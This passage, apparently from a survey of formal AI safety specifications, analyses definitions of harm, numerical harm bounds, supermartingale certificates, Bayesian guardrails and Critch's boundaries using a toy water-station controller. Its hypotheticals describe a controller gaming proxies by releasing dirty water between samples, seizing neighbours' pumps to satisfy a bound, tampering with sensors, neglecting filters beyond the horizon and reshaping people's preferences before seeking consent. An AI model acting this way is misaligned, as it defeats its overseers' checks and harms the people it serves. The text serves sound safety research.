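| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 2 now harms everyone it kills, including patients who would otherwise have died of the disease. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die but would have been cured by Treatment 2, who are 80% of the 20% who die.

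The two groups have published objections to each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is a good objection to that default, but Richens and colleagues also allow standard clinical practice as the default, under which the hospital does harm. The patient with the rare allergy is a harder problem for their definition. If prescribing the drug is standard practice, the doctor took the default action, which by their definition can never harm anyone.

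Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable outside small models. Beckers and colleagues agree that the worst case is intractable and show that computing time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They reply that the models people need in practice will be small, or symmetrical enough to simplify. That is plausible for a lawsuit about one car crash, but much less plausible for a world model covering everything a powerful AI might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call the definition "just a starting point".

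The definition with a default utility has a further problem when applied to a capable system. Treatment 1 has a 16% harm figure only because the hospital also has Treatment 2. If the only alternative were no treatment, Treatment 1 would harm nobody. An AI with very many options will nearly always have had one that would have prevented a given misfortune, so the definition counts much of what the AI fails to prevent as harm. Suppose a household at the station falls ill but might have stayed well if the controller had seized the neighbours' pumps. The definition then counts leaving the neighbours alone as harming that household, and a strict limit on harm would push the controller towards seizing the pumps. Making it the default action to leave the neighbours alone removes that pressure.

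### Doing nothing while in charge

Ammann's 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme also uses a default action. Her example of a specification limits how likely harm may be, compared with a "do-nothing counterfactual". The phrase has at least two readings:

- *excess risk*: the probability of harm under the controller, minus the probability of harm if it does nothing;
- *caused harm*: the probability that harm occurs and would not have occurred if the controller had done nothing.

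Excess risk and caused harm can differ widely. Treatment 2 cuts mortality from 50% to 20%, so its excess risk is negative, yet it kills 10% of patients who would have lived. Excess risk allows lives saved to offset lives taken. Beckers and colleagues recount the same argument among statisticians about medicine. Dawid and Senn would treat whenever treatment raises average survival, while Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to patients whom the treatment kills. Dalrymple's earlier thesis uses the caused-harm reading, since it limits injuries to people who would otherwise have been unhurt.

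Excess risk is easier to verify because the station's table is enough to compute it. Caused harm also depends on how the hidden draws pair the outcomes of repairing with those of continued pumping, which the table doesn't show. Contamination during a repair might happen only in hours when continued pumping would also have caused it, or the repair itself might let the dirt in. Both possibilities fit the table but give different amounts of caused harm.

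The thesis does not define "doing nothing", and the phrase is ambiguous for a system already in charge of something. At the station, it could mean that the controller stops sending commands and the pumps keep running, or that it shuts the pumps down. Starting from N, a controller that pumps in N and repairs in D reaches F within thirty days with a probability of about 0.0008. The probability is about 0.014 if the pumps are left running unattended and zero if they are switched off.

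If the council allows an excess risk of 0.0005, the repairing controller fails when compared with a shutdown. It passes easily when compared with unattended pumps, but so would a controller eighteen times as dangerous.

A worse flaw of the shutdown baseline is that every controller passes under both readings if the council also counts a dry town as a harmful outcome. Switching off then leads to harm with certainty after 48 hours, so no controller can have a positive excess risk or cause harm that would not have happened anyway. The more a town depends on a system, the less this baseline restricts what the system may do. This dependence also tends to grow over time, as human operators retire and nobody practises running the pumps by hand.

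A better baseline would be a specified handover, for example to a simple backup controller or a trained crew. Ammann's thesis already describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system, so engineers would have to model the backup anyway. The council would still have to justify its choice, because a poor backup would make the specification lax.

### Measurable substitutes

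Engineers can often avoid defining harm by limiting something they can measure. A specification for a self-driving car can forbid collisions, one for automated drug research can limit the toxicity of the molecules it proposes, and one for the station can cap the concentration of a contaminant. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already routinely use such specifications when designing automatic controllers.

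Definitions of harm that list specific events, such as collisions, are easier to verify because they refer only to what actually happens. Whether two vehicles have collided depends on their positions, so a verifier needs a model of how vehicles move but does not need a utility, a default or an alternative course of events for comparison. "No collision" is also a safety property in the strict sense, which a monitor can check during a single run. Engineers can apply it to the whole car even though nobody can write a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly.

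These substitutes are proxies, so by Goodhart's law they can become less reliable as a system optimizes harder against them. Suppose 1,000 pumping schedules keep measured contamination under its limit, but ten do so only by releasing dirty water between samples. A schedule picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these ten. If dirty water is cheaper to supply, the ten may also be the cheapest schedules, in which case a controller that searches all 1,000 for the lowest cost will always choose one of them.

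The other substitutes have similar gaps. A car can avoid hitting anything by braking so sharply that the cars behind it hit one another. Two molecules can each fall below a toxicity limit but be poisonous together.

Richens and colleagues give a numerical example of the same effect. They used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, and counted a patient as harmed to the extent that symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose kept 98% of that effect and caused 90% less harm. These figures come from the model, not from patients given the lower dose, but they show how steeply harm can rise near the maximum of a reasonable measure.

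Engineers can respond by measuring more things or setting stricter limits. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can examine those cases before a controller exploits them. This can expose a gap in one candidate, but not one that all the candidates share.

The causal definition has the same weakness, because the utility function is also a proxy for what people care about. If it covers illness and dry taps but omits the price of water, a controller can make water unaffordable without causing harm in the formal sense.

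## Bounding the probability of harm over time

Once the council has settled what counts as harm, it has to choose how much risk of harm to accept and over what period. A *harm bound* fixes both numbers. Let K be the set of models that the engineers consider possible, T the time horizon and ε the largest acceptable probability. A policy π meets the bound if

P [ ◇≤T F | m, π ] ≤ ε for every model m in K.

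Suppose the engineers know only that an hour of repair causes contamination with a probability between 0.00005 and 0.0002. The policy then has to meet the bound on harm at 0.0002, even if most of the engineers think the true probability is closer to 0.0001.

### The station over a year

The station runs normally for 100 hours on average before it degrades, and a repair takes a little over an hour, so the station breaks down about 87 times a year. With hourly repair, about one breakdown in 9,000 ends in F. If the controller keeps pumping in D instead, about one in 500 does. The risks over longer periods follow from these figures.

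| Policy | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump in N, repair in D | 0.08% | 0.96% | 9.2% |
| Keep pumping in both | 1.4% | 16% | 82% |

If the council sets ε at 1% and T at one year, the repairing controller narrowly passes. But it fails if K includes the model with a contamination probability of 0.0002, because the yearly risk in that model is 1.9%.

The bound needs a time horizon because small hourly risks add up. Even a station that repairs every fault eventually reaches F, after about 104 years on average. Without a time horizon T, the bound would exclude every policy that keeps the water running.

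### Sharing out the risk

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 100 such stations, and each independently has a 1% chance of contamination in a year. The chance of at least one contamination that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the national risk at or below 1%, the regulator can limit each station's risk to 0.01%. This limit is sufficient even if the failures are linked, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

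A limit on the total probability of harm has to be divided among both time periods and kinds of harm. A limit of 1% over ten years leaves about 0.1% for each year, and if the council also worries about floods and chlorine leaks, it has to reserve part of that 0.1% for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American launch regulators once divided their limit by kind of harm. They set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch with little toxic risk could now have a higher risk from debris.

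Small shares also give the controller more reason to take over the neighbours' pumps. If the council lowers ε from 1% to 0.1% a year, hourly repair passes only with the takeover, which brings the annual risk to 0.096%. If ε is 0.01%, hourly repair fails even with the takeover.

The chance that the model is wrong also counts toward the 1% limit. Since ε now stands for the harm bound, η denotes the chance per hour that the model is wrong. The formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give for model error then becomes (1 − η)ⁿ. With η at one in a million and n at 8,760 hours, the chance that the model stays correct throughout is about 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% is nearly as large as the risk of contamination within the model, and together they come to about 1.8%. To keep the total under 1%, the council would need an η of about one in 20 million.

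The formula suits errors that arise as time passes, such as a new pipe that nobody adds to the drawings. If the engineers started with the wrong bacterial growth rate, that error does not become more likely each hour. They can account for that uncertainty better by adding models with other growth rates to K.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators of dangerous technologies have chosen values of ε for decades. The reactor figures in this table come from an informal compilation, *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, and the others come from Koessler and colleagues.

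| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| US reactors | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| US reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁵ a year |
| French and Russian reactors | Core damage | 10⁻⁵ a year |
| French and Russian reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁷ a year |
| UK nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
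| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ a year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ a year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

With hourly repair, the station's risk is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, roughly a thousand times the aviation limit. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts the safety functions of electronic systems into four levels. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a version of the same compilation, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁵ times an hour at the lowest level and 10⁻⁸ at the highest. The station would meet the limit for the lowest level but narrowly exceed the second level's limit of 10⁻⁶.

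When regulators set two risk limits, they often require operators whose risk falls between them to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, operators must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The same ε cannot suit both an event that kills one person and an event that kills a thousand, so many regulators draw a curve of permitted frequency against the number of deaths. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a *societal risk curve* and suggest that society could impose one on AI developers. In the notation used here, the curve is a series of harm bounds, with a smaller ε for larger disasters.

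Regulators set few of these numbers by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many cap an individual's yearly risk of death at one in a million. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. The British and Swiss figures for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, though they cover different activities.

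### Limits proposed for AI

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The text let them define the thresholds by what a model can do, and most developers did. A *capability threshold* is a skill, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that these thresholds are still the usual practice. It objects that they mostly show that harm is possible and leave out how likely it is, which also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well society can defend itself.

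*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability. The framework mentions "millions of deaths" but gives no probability for them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify a danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

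Koessler and colleagues want developers to state limits on risk itself, but they do not propose a number. They do not think such a limit should decide a release by itself, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend that developers first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and for now rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the acceptable level.

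In a forum comment, Dalrymple (writing as davidad) gave "1 catastrophic event per millennium" as an example of a reasonable threshold. This is about 0.1% a year, ten times the frequency that British transport regulators call unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths, and a catastrophe from AI could be far larger. If 100 AI systems shared this allowance equally, each would be limited to 10⁻⁵ a year, the same as the French limit for core damage. His earlier plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, has the founding coalition set T to some number of decades. A longer period would give researchers more time to solve alignment in a more ambitious form, but it would also lock in the coalition's choices for longer. Over 30 years, one event per millennium amounts to a risk of about 3%.

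Many developers measure *marginal risk*, the increase in risk over some baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure where AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. The weakness of this measure is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers compare a new model with their own previous one and others with competitors' models, so the total risk can rise without anyone exceeding a limit. For example, if each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the risk left by the one before, ten successive models can all stay within the limit while raising the total by one percentage point.

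### A certificate that a simple program can check

A *supermartingale certificate* bounds the risk in a real water system without listing every trajectory, which nobody can do. Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA includes these certificates among the proofs that a powerful but untrusted AI could search for and a simple, formally verified program could then check.

A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next, like a gambler's money in a casino where no game favours the player. The engineer builds one for the station by giving each state a danger score: 0 for N, 0.00011 for D and 1 for F. The argument for a year of hourly repair is as follows.

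1. From N, the average score one hour later is 0.01 × 0.00011, so it rises by 0.0000011.
2. From D, the average score one hour later is 0.0999 × 0.00011 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 0.000111, so it rises by slightly less than 0.0000011.
3. Add 0.0000011 to the score for every hour left in the year. This addition shrinks by 0.0000011 each hour, which cancels the rise, so the total never rises on average.
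4. At the start of the year, with the station in N, the total is 8,760 × 0.0000011, or about 0.0096.
5. Stop counting when the station enters F or the year ends. The average total at that moment is still at most 0.0096. Every trajectory that entered F has a total of at least 1 and none has a total below 0, so the probability of having entered F is at most 0.96%.

Steps 3 to 5 are the same for every system, so a checker only has to confirm steps 1 and 2. If K contains several models, the checker has to confirm both steps in each model. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers runs from 0 to 10. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and one with a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10.

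The certificate for the station is very tight only because the scores were chosen well. With a score of 0.001 for D, the same argument is still valid but gives a bound of 8.8%, about nine times the true risk. A safe policy can therefore fail certification, although no dangerous policy passes as long as the model is right.

It is hard to find scores that satisfy the inequality in every state of a large system. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that nobody will ever know enough to prove that no unlucky coincidence will lead to catastrophe, and proposes to bound the probability with stochastic model checking, the automatic analysis of random systems. A commenter replied that a realistic world model has too many states and actions for methods that first build a full table of transitions. A supermartingale certificate does not require the table, but someone still has to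 prove the inequality for every state, including states nobody has thought about. A coarser model would have fewer states, but engineers would have to show that it does not leave out any danger.

### A bound learned from data

The certificate takes the set of models as given. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that must learn its model from observations, and asks how the AI can bound the risk of an action while still unsure which theory of the world is true.

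Bounding the probability of harm is like relying on a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote is unsafe because that member may be in the minority. Adopting the highest estimate of harm is safe, but a single member with an absurd theory could then block every action. One proposed method therefore adopts the highest estimate among the members whose theories are still plausible.

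Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a *posterior* probability as data arrive. The method ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the sum of that posterior and the posteriors of all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method keeps the true theory for as long as the system runs.

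The proof also uses a supermartingale, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Under the true theory, this quantity never rises on average, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The paper's analogy is a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than one chance in ten of rising tenfold, an investor could make money on average by holding the share until it rose that much.

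Suppose the risk of contamination in an hour of repair is 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 under three theories, whose posteriors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.00028. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the council wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.005. The method then keeps all three theories, and the bound is 0.01, 100 times the leading theory's estimate.

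Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, one can bound the probability of harm using only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. But they do not establish how much data is enough, and the result does not cover agents that act on what they have learned, because their actions change the data they see next.

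The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true theory has to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the system has to compute the posteriors exactly, which is rarely feasible. Someone also has to supply data about harm. Both δ and ε count toward the total risk, because the bound may fail with probability δ. A 95% confidence level is therefore of little use to a council that wants a total risk of 1%, and greater confidence requires a smaller α, which makes the method even more cautious.

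The bound also applies to only one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each together carry a 93% chance of harm. If the station divided a 1% yearly risk budget equally among the hours of the year, the limit for each hour would be about one in a million. That limit would forbid every repair, since an hour of repair carries a risk of one in ten thousand. Yet the station needs only about 96 hours of repair a year, which the yearly budget can cover. The council would do better to keep a running total of the risk taken than to set one limit for every hour.

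Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and a hidden vector determines which features raise the average payout. The agent learns about the vector from its payouts, but the machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a set limit. The team compared several guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, including one that was given the true probabilities.

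With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but won little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories, with sometimes fewer deaths and sometimes more. These results weakly support the method as a practical tool. The game has 1,024 possible vectors with equal priors, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. At values that low, the agent can do hardly anything. At large values of α, the method usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

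Another difficulty is how the system learns that harm has happened. One theory may predict when people fall ill, and another when the contamination sensor reports a problem. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the method keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

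Later work from Bengio's group builds the idea into *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that predicts and explains but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action leads to harm and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. A probability conditional on a scenario is undefined when the scenario has zero probability, so the guardrail can also refuse questions whose premise is too improbable.

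*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the design further. People describe the harmful events in ordinary language, and the system considers several interpretations of their words. The guardrail now withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more compared with giving no prediction. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm.) A second limit applies to the increase over a whole trajectory, so this version does deal with the accumulation of small risks.

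A limit on log-odds is a relative limit, so it lets the system add more risk in situations that are already dangerous. An increase of 0.1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.1. If the risk of harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent, the limit permits about 0.01 percentage points of extra risk. If that risk is 10%, the limit permits almost 1 percentage point.

### Objections to a numerical bound

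A critic can fairly call any particular ε arbitrary, because the British and Swiss limits are so far apart. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. This is a good argument for stating a number, but it does not help to choose one. Dalrymple's thesis included a plan to fund two to four teams of social scientists to work out how the people affected could set the limit together.

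A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require developers to use outside assessors who each judge one step of a scenario without seeing the whole. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the risk that someone acquires a pathogen and another the risk of its release. Some harms may not fit the method. Ziosi and colleagues report continuing disagreement over whether discrimination or deception can be translated into the terms of risk management.

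A harm bound does not cover what happens after T. A controller with a one-year bound could save money by neglecting the filters and still meet the bound, as long as the filters are likely to last the year. Koessler and colleagues see the same gap in a 12-month limit for AI, because building a biological weapon may take several years.

A longer T covers more of these delayed harms but requires a model that is reliable for longer. The council could instead separate the period of operation from the period over which it counts harm, for example by approving the controller for one month and counting any contamination that its actions cause over ten years. It could also require the station to be in N with sound filters at the end, so that neglect violates the specification before it hurts anyone. Renewing the proof each day for the year ahead is a weaker remedy, because a controller whose yearly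 risk is always just under 1% would pass every day for ten years and still have a 9% chance of contaminating the water in that time.

The most serious objection is that AI risk is hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues call this the main argument against relying on risk limits, since there have been few incidents to learn from and there may be dangers nobody has imagined. Confirming Dalrymple's figure of one catastrophe per millennium from experience alone would take about 3,000 years, for the same reason that confirming the station's monthly limit would take nearly 250. Reactor designers face a similar problem, since no plant runs for the 10,000 years it would take to test a core-damage limit of 10⁻⁴ a year.

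Engineers make up for the lack of data by breaking a rare event into more common ones. A *fault tree* shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. If two contamination sensors each miss one event in a thousand and their failures are independent, both miss the same event one time in a million. Engineers can test each sensor separately in a reasonable time. Near misses and small accidents provide further data.

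The result holds only if the sensors fail independently. If one in a hundred of the first sensor's failures comes from a power cut that also disables the second, the chance of missing an event rises to about eleven in a million. An AI controller that gained from a false reading could similarly raise this chance by interfering with both sensors at once, and testing each sensor separately would not reveal it.

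## Preserving the boundaries of people and systems

A harm bound limits how often something goes wrong, but an AI could still meet it by seizing the neighbours' pumps or cutting off every household that might draw dirty water. Some researchers therefore want a specification that forbids an AI from crossing a person's *boundary*, the interface between the person's inside and their surroundings through which influence passes. Broader versions also protect the boundaries of animals, institutions and states.

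The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the main formal version of this idea. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) argues that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and easier to identify. Observers can measure how much information passes between two systems, but can only infer preferences from behaviour. If he is right, an AI could respect a person's boundary without a full theory of what the person wants.

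### Markov blankets

The formal idea starts from the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Let V stand for the variables inside, E for those outside and B for the blanket between them. B is a Markov blanket if

Pr(V, E | B) = Pr(V | B) × Pr(E | B),

where Pr stands for probability. An observer who already knows B learns nothing more about V by looking at E.

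Suppose a river's level affects a house only through the pressure in its supply pipe. Someone who doesn't know the pressure can use the river level to predict how fast a bath in the house will fill. Once they know the pressure, the river level no longer improves their prediction, so the pressure is a Markov blanket between the river and the bath.

Swapping V and E leaves the equation unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a person's effects on the world from the world's effects on her.

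### Critch's four parts

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adds time and direction. He treats the world as a chain of states in which each state depends only on the one before, and splits the state at time t into four parts:

- V_t, the inside, which he calls the viscera;
- P_t, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls and which serves as the system's perceptions;
- A_t, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls and which serves as its actions;
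- E_t, the environment.

In this section, A, P and E have only these meanings. The four parts cover the whole world without overlapping, though they need not be separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, the inside and the environment affect each other only through P and A. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks by *mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces an observer's uncertainty about X when the observer already knows Z. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He defines

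- infiltration = Agg_t I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t);
- exfiltration = Agg_t I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t).

Agg combines the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration measures how much influence reaches a person other than through her perceptions. There is such influence if an observer who already knows her inner state, actions and perceptions could better predict what she does next by also learning about the environment. Exfiltration measures how much of her inner state reaches the world other than through her actions, which makes it similar to noninterference but a matter of degree.

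A low leak doesn't make something worth protecting, since even a rock has a fairly clear boundary, as *Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* points out. Critch therefore requires that the inside and the boundary together carry out a decision-making process that preserves the system, including its boundary. He describes this process by a *decision rule*, which predicts V_{t+1} and A_{t+1} from V_t, A_t and P_t. The system survives as long as the rule keeps predicting it reasonably well.

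This condition excludes rocks but probably admits bacteria. Chlorinating the water supply destroys the boundaries of vast numbers of bacteria, so a safety property that protected everything meeting the condition would probably forbid it. People still have to list whose boundaries count, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

### A tap with a remote valve

Suppose a resident wants water and tries to run her tap every hour. Each hour, the controller picks one of two commands, "save water" or "no limit", with equal probability and independently of earlier hours. The command is part of E, and the tap setting is part of A. The table lists the infiltration for five ways of carrying out the command.

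| What the controller does | Infiltration per hour |
|---|---|
| Displays a notice, which the resident reads and obeys an hour later | 0 bits |
| Closes a remote valve on her tap whenever the command is "save water" | 1 bit |
| The same, but the valve responds only one time in ten | 0.052 bits |
| The valve always responds, but the command is "save water" only one hour in 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| Keeps the valve closed permanently | 0 bits |

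In the third row, the tap is closed in 5% of hours, so its setting has 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the command lowers this to 0.234 bits on average, a reduction of 0.052 bits.

Chris Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* treats low infiltration as the sign that nothing has pierced a boundary. The last row is a serious problem for that reading, because the resident has no water at all, yet the score is zero. The command never changes, so it carries no information. Mutual information measures how two things vary together across the histories that are likely under the model, so it is zero when a controller does the same harmful thing in all of them. The fourth row has a milder form of the same fault, since a complete cut-off one hour in 1,000 scores lower than a feeble valve that usually fails. Taking the maximum over time doesn't help, because every hour has the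 same score.

Engineers could handle the permanently closed valve by setting it to "open" and then "closed" in the world model and comparing what happens to the tap, which measures the valve's effect directly. Alternatively, they could keep the decision rule that described the resident before the controller arrived ("runs the tap when she wants water") and note that it now predicts her behavior poorly. They would still have to choose which interventions to try in the first case and which rule counts as hers in the second.

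### What Dalrymple wants from boundaries

Dalrymple set out his aims in an exchange with Lakin in February 2024, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* He ultimately wants to formalise three injunctions borrowed from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's division of morality into concern, respect and cooperation. The first forbids harming people, and the second disrespecting their autonomy. The third, which he calls the most ambitious, forbids excluding humans from cooperation. Contaminating the resident's water would violate the first, and closing her valve because the controller knows better would violate the second.

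The third idea is the least developed. A superhuman AI might model people so well that it treats them as scripted characters in a game. Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to identify the humans in the world model, then defining a cooperative game in which each of them counts as a player, however predictable they are. He says he hasn't thought much about this direction.

He agreed with Lakin that the boundaries he has in mind are mainly those of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. He also agreed that locating and protecting these boundaries would achieve much, but not all, of what safety should mean. In an earlier comment, included in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he called defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings his favourite target for AI. He considers it far less ambitious than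 "human values" and more natural than *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction from one's makers. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis rests largely on the hope that some such property exists.

### Critch and Garrabrant

Critch wants more general principles for how any two systems with boundaries should treat each other. He conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because all parties can verify that a boundary has been crossed even if their tastes differ. He calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to find. His principles would also apply to the AI's own boundary. He describes a corrigible AI as one that opens its boundary so that people can stop or rewrite it, while respecting the boundary around their thinking about whether to do so.

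*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) distinguishes two ways of defining an agent. The first divides the objects in the world into those inside the agent and those outside. The second factors the set of possible world states into the states the agent can be in and the states everything else can be in. Garrabrant prefers the second because a list of atoms can pick out a human body but not a meme or an algorithm, and he expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful. On his account, a boundary can maintain free will by keeping outside influences from controlling the inside, or privacy by keeping information in.

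Critch replied that he too wants the word to cover abstract boundaries, such as those between social groups, and Garrabrant agreed. They still differ, mostly in purpose. Dalrymple needs less from the concept than either of them, because a verifier only has to check boundaries in a model that people helped to write.

### Cancer, pandemics and breath

Cancer arises inside the boundary. According to an explanation of Dalrymple's plan quoted in Lakin's compilation, a system built on boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because treating it would conflict with leaving the boundary alone. The distinction is less clear when the cause of a cancer comes from outside the boundary, as when the station lets a carcinogen into the water and a resident develops a tumour twenty years later.

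Pandemics raise a different difficulty. A pathogen crosses people's boundaries, but usually the AI didn't release it. A rule that only forbids the AI from crossing boundaries itself would bar it from releasing a virus but not require it to stop one. To protect people from natural pandemics, the rule has to require the AI to prevent crossings by others, and people cross one another's boundaries constantly. Passengers on a crowded bus, for example, breathe in one another's carbon dioxide and perhaps germs.

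A commenter on Lakin and Dalrymple's exchange asks when crossing a boundary becomes a violation. He considers the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol, and finds no single test that settles all three cases. Information measures don't provide such a test, because a harmless smell may carry more bits than a lethal dose of an odourless gas. The council would have to set a limit for each substance, as it already does for drinking water.

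A detailed brain scan also breaks the idea. Lakin remarks that if an observer had such a scan of someone and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from the observer's perspective, and the abstraction would fail. Critch's formula makes the problem worse. Taking the scan causes heavy exfiltration at that moment, but once the AI holds an exact copy of V_t and keeps it up to date, the copy is part of E_t, and the person's actual brain state adds no information to it. Exfiltration from then on is zero, the same score as perfect privacy. If Agg is an average over many years, even the original scan contributes almost nothing to the result. A maximum would preserve the scan's contribution, at least if the model includes the time of the scan.

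Property and municipalities have boundaries too, but physics doesn't determine them. The commenter notes that culture, local law and custom set them, and that they vary widely from place to place. He sees an advantage in this, since engineers could adopt the boundaries that the law already protects. The rule that the controller must leave the neighbours' pumps alone relies on such a boundary. Using legal boundaries is sensible for pumps, but it gives up the claim that boundaries are objective and lets anyone who can change the law move them.

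### Consent and boundary protocols

Dalrymple explains that boundaries alone are not enough, using the example of a surgeon who cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. Without some further rule, an overzealous protector would stop the operation even though the patient had asked for it. He and Critch call the missing rules *boundary protocols*, which would state when a crossing is legitimate.

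Consent also has a scope. In Critch's main example, a homeowner lets an electrician enter the house and change the wiring, but only to repair a thermostat. If the electrician reprograms the thermostat to send messages from the homeowner's email account, he has violated a boundary, even though he touched only electrical equipment. Critch suggests giving an AI both a goal and a scope that limits what it may use, affect and even think about while pursuing the goal.

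The order of steps in a protocol is easy to formalise. For example, "no incision before the patient has signed" is a strict safety property that a simple monitor can enforce, as is "no refund before approval". It is hard to define when a signature, a nod or a click is genuine consent.

Critch's definition offers a partial answer. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but neither organism violates the other's, because each opened up in accordance with its own decision rule. This test doesn't transfer well to people. Taken literally, it permits robbery at gunpoint. The victim perceives the gun, so the infiltration is zero, and she hands over her wallet as her decision rule predicts. The test also has trouble with surgery, because a patient under anaesthetic stops making decisions for several hours,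 even though she agreed to the operation.

An AI could also change what people want before asking for their consent. Critch regards letting someone alter one's preferences as a deep form of opening a boundary. He observes that Bayes' theorem governs how beliefs should change, but there is no comparable rule for preferences. Until someone finds one, no protocol can provide a general test for whether an AI informed a patient or changed her preferences until she agreed. Lakin also holds that even sincere consent doesn't cancel a violation in many cases.

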